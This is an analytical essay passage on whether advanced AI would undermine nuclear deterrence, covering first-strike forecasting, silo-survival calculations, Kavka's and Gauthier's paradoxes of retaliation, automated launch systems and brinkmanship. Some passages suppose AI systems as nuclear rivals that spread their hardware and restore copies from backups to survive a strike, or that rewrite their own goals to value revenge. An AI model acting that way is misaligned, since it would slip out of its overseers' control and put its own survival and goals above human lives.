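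*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* doubts that a large lead in AI would make a disarming strike certain enough to be worth the risk. The attacker would have to destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, as Lalwani and Winter-Levy also argued. Missile defences would only have to stop the weapons that survived, but even this could be very hard. The essay estimates that reliably intercepting a single North Korean missile of one type would take more than 1,600 interceptors in space. Building such a system would also take years, giving the rival time to add warheads or sabotage it.

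On this view, nuclear weapons would mainly buy time. According to the essay, China would probably use that time well, because it has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces until an attack again looked too risky. Russia has a large arsenal but little ability to compete in AI, so it might fall further behind each year, and smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm. These are informal judgements, given without probabilities. A leading state could also apply gradual pressure, taking small concessions that never seem worth a nuclear war, although the essay notes that it is very hard to predict which demand would provoke one. A weaker rival that kept backing down would avoid war but could lose most of what its weapons were meant to protect.

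The danger could be greater if the rivals were themselves AI systems. A reader of the essay commented that an AI system could spread its hardware widely and restore destroyed copies from backups. It might accept losing 99% of its own side to destroy the enemy completely, because the remaining 1% could rebuild without opposition. Even a second-strike force that reliably survived might then not deter it.

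But the threshold depends on both losses, and backups would also make an AI system less vulnerable to attack. If retaliation reduced its prospects by 10 and being struck first reduced them by 20, its threshold would be 50%, and it could reasonably wait through most alarms. If being struck first meant permanent defeat, a loss of 100, its threshold would be 10%. The commenter's argument therefore assumes that whoever wins the first war takes everything. If some copies could hide and rebuild after losing, an AI system would have less reason to strike first.

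## Would exact forecasts of a first strike remove a reason for restraint?

A state's threshold for attack depends on how much it expects to lose by striking first. The examples so far have treated that loss as a known number, but real planners can only calculate what would survive, because nobody has fired hundreds of nuclear missiles at another country's silos, submarines and command posts. A leader who distrusts the calculation has a reason to wait. An AI system that could forecast the result exactly might remove that reason.

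### Four hundred silos

Suppose Southland has 400 missiles in silos, about as many as the United States keeps ready today. Northland aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has a 95% chance of destroying it, independently of the other. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which has a 1 in 400 chance (0.05²). On average, one silo would survive, and the chance that none would is about 37% (0.9975⁴⁰⁰). If each warhead had only an 85% chance, nine silos would survive on average, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 9,000.

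Uncertainty about which figure is right matters more than luck. At least 95% of the time, between zero and three silos will survive if the true figure is 95%, and between four and 15 will survive if it is 85%. If Northland's planners use the wrong figure, the whole range they predict could be wrong.

A superintelligence might settle the question and still be unable to guarantee success. If it established that the 95% figure was correct, it would forecast a 37% chance of destroying every silo, unless it could also tell which individual warheads would fail. To be 90% sure of destroying them all, Northland would need warheads that worked more than 98% of the time.

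Aiming a third warhead at each silo raises the chance of no survivors to about 95%, but this takes 1,200 warheads and assumes that they fail independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all the warheads share a fault that cuts each one's chance of success to 60%. If they had that fault, an average of 64 silos would survive two warheads each, and about 26 would survive three.

### What planners could not test

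In the late 1970s, many American officials feared that Soviet missiles had become accurate enough to destroy most of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their silos. Bunn and Tsipis (1983) looked at such an attack from the Soviet planner's side in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*. They started with the usual calculation for two warheads per silo, then asked how the result would change if some of its estimates were too optimistic.

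| Assumption | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Every missile works | 86% |
| Three-quarters of the missiles work (the starting point for the rows below) | 72% |
| Accuracy is 10% worse than in tests | 66% |
| Reliability is 10% lower | 67% |
| Explosions are 25% less effective | 66% |
| Silos are 20% stronger | 68% |
| Early explosions interfere with later warheads | 65% |
| All five estimates are too optimistic | 45% |
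| The same, and all the warheads land about 280 metres off centre | 31% |

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that a Soviet first strike would probably destroy 70–75% of US missile silos. A Soviet leader who acted on that figure might have found 690 silos intact. Bunn and Tsipis thought it unlikely that everything would go wrong at once, but they considered their margins of error conservative. They concluded that a planner could not be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half the silos.

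Some of these doubts came from a shortage of tests. The United States typically flew a new missile only 25 to 30 times before relying on it, because each flight could cost more than $10 million. Suppose Northland flies 30 missiles and two fail. If it initially considered true success rates of 95% and 85% equally likely, it should now put the chance of the higher rate at about 71%. A perfect reasoner would get the same answer from those flights.

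The tests also differed from war. American test warheads fell into the lagoon of Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll with some of the calmest air in the world. Most Soviet test flights covered 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000. No test had ever exposed a silo to a nearby nuclear explosion. The two countries had stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in the early 1960s, when the hardest targets were about a tenth as strong as the silos of 1983.

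Reliability figures could be wrong too. A 1980 article in The New York Review of Books recounts a January 1967 Pentagon meeting where the head of the Minuteman II programme admitted that faulty guidance systems had put about 40% of the new missiles out of action. He had taken over the programme the previous summer and been assured that there were no problems.

In the same article, the physicist Richard Garwin pointed out that both countries tested their missiles east to west or west to east, but would fire them north over the pole in a war. Whenever engineers tried a new missile or a new route, the shots clustered around a slightly different point, and the engineers had to adjust the guidance to move the cluster back onto the target. They would have no chance to do this after the first shots over the pole. By one estimate in the article, a strong jet stream could push a warhead more than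 300 metres off course. According to Bunn and Tsipis, a Soviet warhead had to explode within about 300 metres of a Minuteman silo to destroy it.

An error of this kind does not average out, just as a flaw shared by copies of an AI system does not. If the wind or a mistake in the gravity map shifts 2,000 warheads the same way, they will tend to hit or miss together, which makes the result of the attack harder to predict than if their errors were independent.

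James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, told a Senate subcommittee in 1974 that neither side could acquire a high-confidence first strike. If accuracy in war fell even slightly short, he said, American counterforce capability "goes to the dogs very quickly". He wanted both Soviet leaders and American presidents to know this. An Air Force colonel rejected Garwin's argument, saying that gravity and weather were unimportant "if we have done our homework right".

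Timing was a further difficulty. If two warheads reached a silo together, radiation from the first explosion would destroy the second warhead. If the second came seconds later, it would fly into a fireball and debris. The largest particles could take 20 minutes to fall, and dust would stay longer. But if the attacker waited, missiles that had survived the first wave could launch through the dust before the second wave arrived. A rising missile travels much more slowly than an incoming warhead, so the dust damages it less. The attacker could try to prevent those launches by setting off explosions above the silos at regular intervals, but this would use more warheads.

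The bombers made the timing even harder. Some American bombers could take off within 15 minutes, so only missiles from nearby submarines could catch them on the ground. Those missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos, and the land-based missiles that could destroy them took about half an hour to arrive. If Soviet forces launched both kinds of missile at once, explosions at the bomber bases would give the silo crews more than 15 minutes' warning.

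Better weapons could remove some of this protection. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that missiles that missed by half as much on average would destroy more than 80% of the silos even if other estimates were somewhat wrong, because a weapon twice as accurate as it needs to be has a margin for error. They also warned that a strike with fewer civilian deaths and a more predictable outcome would be more tempting.

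### Who is most certain?

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied where accuracy figures came from. He argued in part that a test supports a claim about war only if people judge the test to be similar enough to war. *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008) applies this argument to newer weapons. The test data cannot settle whether a test is similar enough.

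MacKenzie also described a "certainty trough". People who make the measurements know the weaknesses in them and have some doubts. People committed to the programme who only use the results have the fewest doubts, while outsiders and supporters of rival weapons have the most. A 2007 blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"*, objects that this puts two different things, closeness to the work and political interest, on one scale. Barry Goldwater, the 1964 presidential candidate, doubted the accuracy of missiles, but he also wanted the country to rely more on bombers.

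The pattern is just as worrying even though the objection is fair, because a president deciding whether to attack would probably hear from senior officers, who use the accuracy figures, not from the engineers who produced them. An AI adviser that passed on the engineers' doubts would give the president a more honest forecast and perhaps make an attack less tempting.

### One crisis in ten

A better forecast can encourage or prevent an attack, depending on what a leader would have believed without it. Suppose Northland gains 1 if a disarming strike succeeds, loses 9 if it fails, and neither gains nor loses by waiting. Striking is better than waiting only if the chance of success is above 90%. In nine crises out of ten, Southland has a submarine at sea that Northland cannot find, and a strike would fail. In the tenth, because of repairs or bad luck, all of Southland's weapons are exposed and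 a strike would succeed.

If Northland cannot tell these crises apart, it estimates a 10% chance of success each time. A strike then has an expected value of (0.1 × 1) − (0.9 × 9) = −8, so Northland never attacks. With a perfect forecast, it attacks in the one crisis in ten when the submarines cannot protect Southland, because uncertainty no longer deters it. Over 20 crises, the chance of at least one attack is about 88%, even though Northland's weapons and goals are the same.

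The forecast has to be extremely accurate to have this effect. If it is right 95% of the time, a strike has only a 68% chance of success after a favourable forecast, because strikes would fail in most crises and even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Northland therefore still waits. At 98% accuracy the chance is 84%, and it waits again. In this example, Northland starts to attack only when accuracy passes about 98.8%, so improvements below that level don't change its decision. With a forecast that is right 99% of the time, it attacks in about 11% of crises, and one attack in 12 fails.

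Now suppose Northland's generals assure their leader that a strike has a 95% chance of success in every crisis, when the true chance is still 10%. Northland attacks in the first crisis, and nine times out of ten the strike is a disaster for both countries. If its leader had a perfect forecast and believed it, Northland would wait in those nine cases. Waltz's examples of governments that drifted into wars they expected to be easy suggest this benefit could be real.

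Leaders of nuclear states have mostly behaved like the cautious Northland. Winter-Levy pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders did not want another war or to be seen as the aggressor. Exact forecasts are more likely to remove a restraint on such governments than to add one, but they can remove one only if a strike would sometimes succeed. If at least one of Southland's submarines is always hidden at sea, an exact forecast will always show that a strike would fail.

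The example also treats anything less than complete success as failure, and strategists disagree about that. According to Winter-Levy, most academics hold that the number of surviving weapons hardly matters once a few can destroy cities, so being able to destroy 90% of a rival's arsenal is of little use. But he said American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. If damage limitation is the goal, exact forecasts would matter more often. A president who thought war almost certain might be tempted to strike first by a reliable prediction that nine missiles would survive, but not by a prediction of anywhere between nine and 100.

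### Have arsenals become easier to destroy?

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The End of MAD?* (2006) that a successful first strike had become possible. They used standard unclassified formulas to model a surprise American attack on Russia in peacetime, when most Russian submarines were in port and most mobile missiles were at their bases. In the model, the attack had a good chance of destroying Russia's entire long-range arsenal, even if American weapons were somewhat less accurate or reliable than expected. Lieber and Press said this did not guarantee that a real attack would succeed.

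Critics disputed both that the United States had such an advantage and that it wanted one. The model's result also depends heavily on surprise. In a crisis, Russia could send submarines to sea and missile trucks into the forests, which would make the model's list of targets out of date. To keep surprise, a government would have to attack while relations were calm, when it had the least reason to.

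In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that better accuracy and better sensors were making arsenals more vulnerable in general. They estimated that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a very strong silo in 1985 and about an 80% chance in 2017. At 80%, two independent warheads per silo would leave 16 of Southland's 400. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas challenged the argument in an exchange titled *New Era or New Error?*

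Greater accuracy could also weaken a moral restraint. Pimpale, citing the 2017 paper, argues that warheads landing within metres of a silo could be small enough to produce little or no fallout. He thinks a counterforce strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, a death toll within the range of wars that states have been willing to start.

Small arsenals provide the best evidence that uncertainty can deter. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese arms-control scholar Wu Riqiang used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate how much of China's force would have survived a first strike. He found that China's ability to retaliate had never been assured, and inferred that Chinese leaders were content with a low standard for deterrence. They apparently relied on rivals being unsure they could destroy the whole force.

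A calculation shows why this might work. Suppose a country has 20 missiles on trucks, and each missile has a 10% chance of surviving an attack. The attacker should expect to destroy 18, but the chance that at least one survives is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If AI let the attacker follow every truck and cut each missile's chance of surviving to 0.5%, the chance of at least one survivor would fall below 10%. China has since built more than 300 new silos, so Wu's results may no longer describe its position. Smaller nuclear powers such as North Korea may still depend on an attacker's doubt that it could destroy every missile.

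### Could anyone make such a forecast?

Good modelling can replace some missing data. The United States has not tested a nuclear explosive since 1992 and relies on computer simulations to judge whether its warheads still work. But engineers built those simulations on data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions, and nobody has data from a large disarming strike.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani emphasise that a strike can't be rehearsed against the real target. If Northland tried out its malware on Southland's command network, Southland might think the attack had begun. Northland would have to practise on a model of the network, which would only be as good as its knowledge of the network's closely guarded design. A superintelligence could learn more than human analysts from the same limited evidence, but two different networks might fit that evidence equally well.

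The tests that do exist may be misleading. Spinardi describes how the American missile defence programme, which an attacker might need to stop any surviving missiles, came under political pressure to produce successful tests. Officials chose decoys that looked very different from a warhead to the interceptor's sensor. Even so, two of the three interception attempts under President Clinton failed, one because of a plumbing fault in the sensor's cooling system and the other because the interceptor did not separate from its booster. A forecasting system trained on these tests would have little data on the decoys an enemy would use.

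Northland would also have to find every target. Seawater blocks radar, and Winter-Levy noted that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Pimpale thinks that satellites could find submarines by the faint wakes they leave on the surface or with lasers that reach 200 metres down, though the lasers need clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow them. At times from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were then noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. According to Winter-Levy, the Navy never tracked them well enough for a disarming strike.

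A mix of weapons makes a successful first strike harder. If Northland had a 95% chance of destroying all Southland's silos, and independent 95% chances of destroying all its trucks and all its submarines, the chance of destroying everything would be about 86% (0.95³), which is below the 90% it needs. Northland might also have to predict what isolated crews would do. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that no sensor can read and that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed.

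RAND researcher Edward Geist argues more broadly in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may make war more uncertain rather than less, since the hiding side can use AI too. He draws on computer science and the history of strategy and deception. He also suggests that some of the problems involved in finding every weapon may be computationally too hard for even extremely advanced AI to solve. His argument is theoretical, and Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far. A problem that cannot be solved perfectly in every case may still have approximate solutions that are good enough in practice, although a disarming strike leaves unusually little room for error.

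Southland can use forecasts too. It knows where its submarines are and how strong its silo doors are, so with equally capable AI it should be able to find its own weaknesses sooner and more accurately than Northland can. In the earlier example, it would learn which crises left all its weapons exposed and keep another submarine at sea. The United States did something similar after the RAND study of bomber bases in the early 1950s showed how vulnerable its force was.

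Many countermeasures are cheap. Lalwani mentioned covering roads with netting and building dummy missile trucks, and Winter-Levy added that driving the real trucks faster enlarges the area an attacker must search. They therefore think a country could protect its arsenal without matching its rival's AI. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, also doubt that AI would easily neutralise nuclear forces. They point out that the weapons are simple machines with no network connection, so nobody can hack them directly. They accept, however, that the systems carrying launch orders might be vulnerable.

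Pimpale is less confident that the defender can keep up. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. Southland can then overwhelm Northland's defences by building more missiles. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, an interceptor might cost only $100,000, and each new missile would cost Southland ten times what Northland spent to stop it. He bases this partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend much of their money on office and engineering work. Factories, fuel and launches would still cost money, and the hundredfold saving is an illustration rather than a forecast.

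Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether the threatened state can adapt in time, as *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also argued. Rivals would notice thousands of new interceptors or sensors spreading through the ocean, but a sudden improvement in how a state analyses data it already collects could be almost invisible. Southland might then be vulnerable for months without knowing it, while Northland's forecasts became accurate enough to make an attack worthwhile. Even then, Winter-Levy expects slow bureaucracies and fear of error to delay Northland. They would restrain it less if an AI system made the decision.

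Southland's repairs could also create new dangers. Goldstein and Salib suggest that if Southland feared an attack might kill its leaders, it might let more officers order a launch. It might also build a system that fired automatically unless someone sent it a coded signal at regular intervals. Either measure would make a disarming strike harder to plan but could also start a war by accident.

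## Would a perfectly rational rival carry out its threat to retaliate?

A second-strike force deters an attack only if the attacker expects its owner to use it. The first-strike calculations assumed that Southland would fire whatever missiles it had left. But Southland makes the threat to prevent an attack, and by the time it must decide whether to fire, the threat has already failed.

### Working backwards from the last move

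Suppose Northland would gain 100 by attacking but lose 10,000 if Southland retaliated. Southland would lose 9,000 from the attack and another 500 if it retaliated, because retaliating would spread fallout and provoke further strikes from Northland's remaining missiles.

| What happens | Result for Northland | Result for Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Northland does not attack | 0 | 0 |
| Northland attacks and Southland holds its fire | +100 | −9,000 |
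| Northland attacks and Southland retaliates | −9,900 | −9,500 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first and using it to work out the one before. Southland decides last. Retaliation would not bring back anyone it has lost and would raise its loss from 9,000 to 9,500, so it does not retaliate. Northland can do the same calculation in advance, so it expects to gain 100 and attacks. Southland fails to deter the attack even though its submarines survive and its orders could reach them.

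In ordinary disputes, reputation often solves this problem. A shopkeeper may spend more on prosecuting a thief than the stolen goods were worth, because it discourages the next thief. Reputation matters less to a country that has lost most of its cities, because it has much less of a future to protect. The result also assumes that Southland would gain nothing it values from retaliating. If it wanted revenge for its own sake, or if a counterattack would save some of its remaining people, firing might be the better choice.

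### Intending what one would not do

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) examined a moral version of the problem. He imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. Retaliating would be wrong, because the nation knows it would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to end the human race.

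Kavka argued that it could still be right to form the intention to retaliate, because an intention can change what a rival does even if nobody ever carries it out. Suppose a sincere intention to retaliate lowers the chance of an attack on Southland from 20% to 1%. Retaliating would raise Southland's loss from an attack from 9,000 to 9,500, but its expected loss would still fall from 1,800 (0.2 × 9,000) to 95 (0.01 × 9,500).

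But a rational and moral agent apparently cannot form this intention. To intend an act rationally, an agent needs reasons for doing it, and this agent knows that it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. It can promise itself to fire, but it has no grounds for expecting to keep the promise. In Kavka's words, it is "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". He concluded that a good agent might have to corrupt itself deliberately, for example through re-education that taught it to value retribution above innocent lives.

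Kavka later invented a puzzle that isolates the problem of intending to do something you will have no reason to do. A scholar will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at reading intentions, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. By morning you will have nothing to gain from drinking. If you can see this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink, and without that intention you don't get the million. A state facing a superintelligent rival would be in a similar position if the rival could detect a bluff as reliably as the scholar can.

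### Gauthier's defence, and his retreat

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that a rational agent would carry out the threat. In his view, retaliating completes a rational plan if forming the intention to retaliate offered the best expected result and the agent still thinks it reasoned correctly at the time. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, described Gauthier's work as a challenge to the central dogma that it is always rational to maximise one's own expected utility.

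Gauthier would also drink the toxin. He pointed out that most people would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in their mouth set to release the toxin at eight, if that were the only way to convince the scholar. If it is rational to accept that arrangement, he argued, it must be rational simply to decide to drink and avoid the uncomfortable night.

In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, the philosopher David Lewis (1984) held that this confused two separate acts. He thought it could be right to form an intention today and wrong to retaliate tomorrow, without contradiction. On his view, a rational agent may have good reason to commit itself to irrational behaviour. Brams and Kilgour, who modelled deterrence mathematically, objected that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if some prior commitment ensures that the agent will carry out the threat. The couch and the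 tube would provide that commitment, but a decision alone might not.

Gauthier later withdrew much of his defence. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he compared threats with assurances. A farmer assures his neighbour that if she helps with his harvest this week, he will help with hers in two weeks. If she helps, he has to do some unwelcome work in return, but he is still better off than if he had never offered. Someone who makes a threat, by contrast, has to carry it out only if it fails, and doing so leaves them worse off than if they had never made it.

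Gauthier still thought that a policy of making threats could be rational. Suppose a firm's policy of punishing competitors who cut prices prevents nine price cuts, each of which would have cost it 10, and the firm spends 30 on punishing a tenth. The policy still leaves it 60 ahead, so it has a reason to keep to it. No such gains could make up for carrying out a threat that brings disaster on whoever made it. He concluded that a rational agent "cannot sincerely and wittingly issue an apocalyptic threat", even when doing so would have saved it from serious misfortune. He added that among fully rational people, threats might be irrational altogether.

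His revised argument is persuasive for an agent that reconsiders its plans as it learns more. After a nuclear attack, Southland knows its threat has failed, and its earlier hope of deterring the attack is no reason to add another 500 to its losses. But the argument also means that a rational Southland would need another way to protect itself.

### A doubt of one per cent

Southland can deter Northland without convincing it that retaliation is certain. If q is the probability of retaliation, Northland's expected gain from attacking is 100 − 10,000q, which is negative when q is above 1%. Even if Northland were 98% sure that Southland would not retaliate, it would expect to lose 100 by attacking.

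Human states easily create that much doubt, because a president might be furious or misjudge what retaliation could achieve. Lewis agreed with McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, that uncertainty itself deters, and pointed out that a much smaller American arsenal had apparently been enough to deter Stalin.

Lewis also doubted that leaders would ever know that retaliation was useless. After a large attack, a president would not know how much of the country was left, which enemy weapons remained unfired or whether a limited counterattack might stop the war. Firing at the enemy's remaining missiles could be a reasonable gamble, and it would still do terrible damage. He therefore thought a state could deter its rivals even if it intended to retaliate only when that was right.

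Superintelligent advisers could weaken this argument by removing some of the ignorance. They might tell Southland's president that a counterattack would save lives, or that it would accomplish nothing except revenge. If Northland could predict their answer, it could attack when retaliation would be useless.

The 1% threshold also depends on what is at stake. Northland might expect to lose 5,000 if it left Southland alone, for example because Southland was about to gain a decisive lead in AI. An attack that avoided that loss would be worth 5,000, and only a chance of retaliation above 50% would deter Northland.

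### Rivals who can predict each other

If the rivals are AI systems that can study each other closely, a small doubt about whether the other would retaliate may not last. Suppose Northland initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Southland would retaliate, and a 1% chance is enough to deter it. Northland then examines Southland's decision-making with a method that is right 95% of the time, and the method predicts no retaliation. The probability falls to about 0.6%, so Northland attacks. If the initial estimate had been 50%, an attack would have been worthwhile only if the method was right more than 99% of the time.

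Predicting a human state would be harder. Several people may be able to retaliate, and some of them may not know what they would do. Suppose Southland has four submarines whose crews could fire without further orders, and Northland is 99% sure that any given crew would hold its fire. If the crews decide independently, there is still about a 4% chance that at least one will fire. Four copies of the same AI system would give Southland much less protection, because they would probably all make the same decision.

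Close prediction also helps an agent that really would retaliate, because its rival can see that it is not bluffing. If Northland mistook a Southland that would retaliate for a harmless one only once in 1,000 times, and attacked only then, Southland's expected loss would be 9.5, compared with 9,000 for a harmless Southland that Northland correctly recognised.

Philosophers disagree about whether this gives a perfectly rational agent a reason to retaliate. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its act will cause, and firing after an attack causes only further losses. Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, an agent should choose as if it were also determining what accurate predictors expect of it. Southland might then retaliate because being an agent that does so usually prevents the attack, and it would accept the extra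 loss of 500 on the rare occasions when Northland predicted wrongly. Telling the agent to maximise expected value does not settle the disagreement, because the two theories have different ways of calculating that value.

### Becoming an agent that retaliates

A defender that would not retaliate could hand the decision to someone or something that would. Kavka called such delegates "retaliation-agents" and listed three kinds: people who badly want to punish the attack, machines programmed to respond automatically, and the defender's future self, with changed values. A government could use the first two. An AI system might find the third much easier than a person would, because it might be able to rewrite its own goals.

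Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) explored this possibility in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They quote the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who suggested in 2008 that an AI might give itself a desire for revenge even when revenge would leave it worse off, and then reveal that desire to an opponent. The AI would make this change only if it was likely to serve the goals it already had. If Southland were such an AI, it could make itself count any failure to retaliate as an additional loss of 1,000. After an attack, not retaliating would then be worth −10,000 and retaliating −9,500, so it would retaliate.

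Retaliation would be rational given Southland's new goals. Lewis considered a similar point about people who give themselves a desire for revenge, and replied that acting on that desire might satisfy it without serving their desires as a whole. This may be a fair criticism of Southland, but it would not reassure Northland, which cares only whether Southland will launch its missiles.

Miller and colleagues say that an AI would usually have reason to change its goals only if it cared how other agents treated it and they could at least partly observe its goals. A system far more powerful than all its rivals would not need to change them. Northland would be deterred only if it could see that Southland now valued retaliation and that the altered system controlled the missiles. This raises the same problem as proving what code a rival is running.

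Northland would also need to know that the change would last. A system that wanted to retaliate would have little reason to remove that desire, since it would judge whether to do so by its new goals. But its earlier self might have hidden a mechanism to restore the old ones. In a story that Miller and colleagues use to introduce their argument, an AI searches its own code for such a mechanism because it cannot trust its memories.

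The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was a partial commitment of this kind. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, three officers in a deep bunker would launch small command rockets, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019). The rockets would fly across the country and trigger the launch of the remaining missiles. An attacker could still hope that the officers would refuse. Such a system also deters a rival only if the rival knows about it, as the scientist in the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* complains when he learns that the Soviets kept their doomsday machine secret.

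### Do people believe an automated threat?

A machine that makes retaliation more believable can also make blackmail more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this in *Delegating Destruction* with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there.

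In one version, humans decide whether to launch, while in the other, Russian AI launches automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed that Putin gave the order, and in the automated version the system is described as switched on. The table shows the effect of automation in each study.

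| Participants | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% without automation | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
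| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference: about 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The first study told participants that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this wording from the second study to make the contrast less stark. Each member of the public read only one version, while the MPs read both in random order, which made the results from their small sample more precise.

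The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation reduced their support for defying the threat by nine points without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The answers are also far from the 1% calculation. MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at about 39% on average, yet some still supported defying the human-controlled threat, perhaps because they placed a very high value on defending an ally.

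The experiments provide reasonable evidence that automation can make a nuclear threat more effective against people, at least in a hypothetical scenario. They are weaker evidence about retaliation after a nuclear attack, because Putin's threat in the scenario protects a conquest. They also leave out the difficult problem of proving that the system is on. Schwartz and Horowitz think a real government might try to prove it through demonstrations and public or private statements, and that rivals would also consider the stakes and the leader's appetite for risk.

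Schwartz and Horowitz say their results are no reason to build such systems, which could malfunction, be hacked or act too fast for anyone to correct a mistake. In a summary for War on the Rocks, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they describe Perimeter as fundamentally defensive but warn that a state might use automation to shield an invasion. They want governments to prepare for rivals tempted to try it.

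Even for a purely defensive state, whether automating retaliation is worth the risk depends on how likely its rival already thinks retaliation is. Suppose an automatic system has a 0.1% chance each year of launching by mistake, or about 5% over 50 years. If Northland already sees a 5% chance that Southland's leaders would retaliate, it is deterred, and Southland would accept the risk of a mistaken launch for almost no benefit. If close prediction of those leaders had reduced the chance to 0.5%, Southland would have a real reason to automate. It could lower the risk of a mistake by making the system wait for confirmed nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, but only if enough of its missiles could survive the wait.

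## Can a rational rival gain by seeming irrational?

In Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario, putting a machine in charge of Russia's missiles helped Putin keep a conquest by making some people less willing to defy him. A leader who merely seemed unable to back down might gain the same advantage. Schelling imagined two trucks loaded with dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for only one. If one truck's reverse gear is visibly broken, the other driver has to back up.

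### The game of Chicken

Game theorists call this situation Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose Northland and Southland have both sent troops to the same island, and there will be a nuclear war if neither backs down. In each cell of the table, Northland's result comes first.

| | Southland backs down | Southland stands firm |
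|---|---|---|
| **Northland backs down** | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |
| **Northland stands firm** | +10, −10 | −1,000, −1,000 |

If Southland is sure that Northland will stand firm, it should back down and lose 10 instead of 1,000. If it is sure that Northland will back down, it should stand firm and gain 10. The same is true for Northland, so either side could win, and the table doesn't determine which. Northland can win by making itself unable to back down, provided Southland sees this in time. In the version with cars, one driver does this by throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

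Northland only has to make Southland slightly doubt that it will back down. If p is the probability that Northland will stand firm, Southland's expected payoff is 10(1 − p) − 1,000p from standing firm and −10p from backing down. The two are equal when p is 1%, so Southland should back down if it thinks there is even a 2% chance that Northland's leader is too proud or too unstable to give way.

### The uses of madness

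Machiavelli wrote in 1517 that it could be wise to simulate madness. In March 1959 Daniel Ellsberg gave a lecture in Boston called "The Political Uses of Madness", one of six on coercion. He described all six as an abstract analysis of threats in bargaining. He was interested in threats that would badly hurt whoever carried them out. A sensible leader has trouble making such a threat believable, but an erratic leader may be able to, and Ellsberg's main example was Hitler.

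Schelling thought the point applied to much more than madness. He described rationality as a set of abilities, such as receiving messages, calculating correctly and controlling one's own agents. Losing one of them can be an advantage, so it may be "perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational". Writers often call this idea the rationality of irrationality. For example, a secret ballot protects voters from bribes and threats because they can't prove how they voted. Similarly, an old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates, which gave the pirates less reason to demand it.

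A perfectly rational AI system could use the same trick without damaging its reasoning. It might cut the only line on which it could receive an ultimatum, or give control of its weapons to a simple device that cannot negotiate. These would be real disabilities, whereas pretending to be mad would work much less well against a rival that can closely study the system's reasoning. A good enough prediction would push the rival's doubt back below 1%.

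### A threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling also explained how a leader who is obviously sane, and would never choose nuclear war, can still use the danger of it. Suppose a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver. The driver could threaten to crash the car unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window, but the hitchhiker would not believe him. If the driver floors the accelerator instead, they both face a real risk of a fatal accident without the driver ever having to decide to crash, and the hitchhiker can end that risk by giving up the gun.

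Schelling defined brinkmanship using the idea of a threat that leaves something to chance. One side presses its rival by raising a shared risk of war that neither fully controls. He pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper further down, where a person may slip despite their best efforts. A small war between nuclear powers puts both of them on that slope, because it makes false alarms, panic and misunderstood orders more likely. He believed that sending American troops to Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky.

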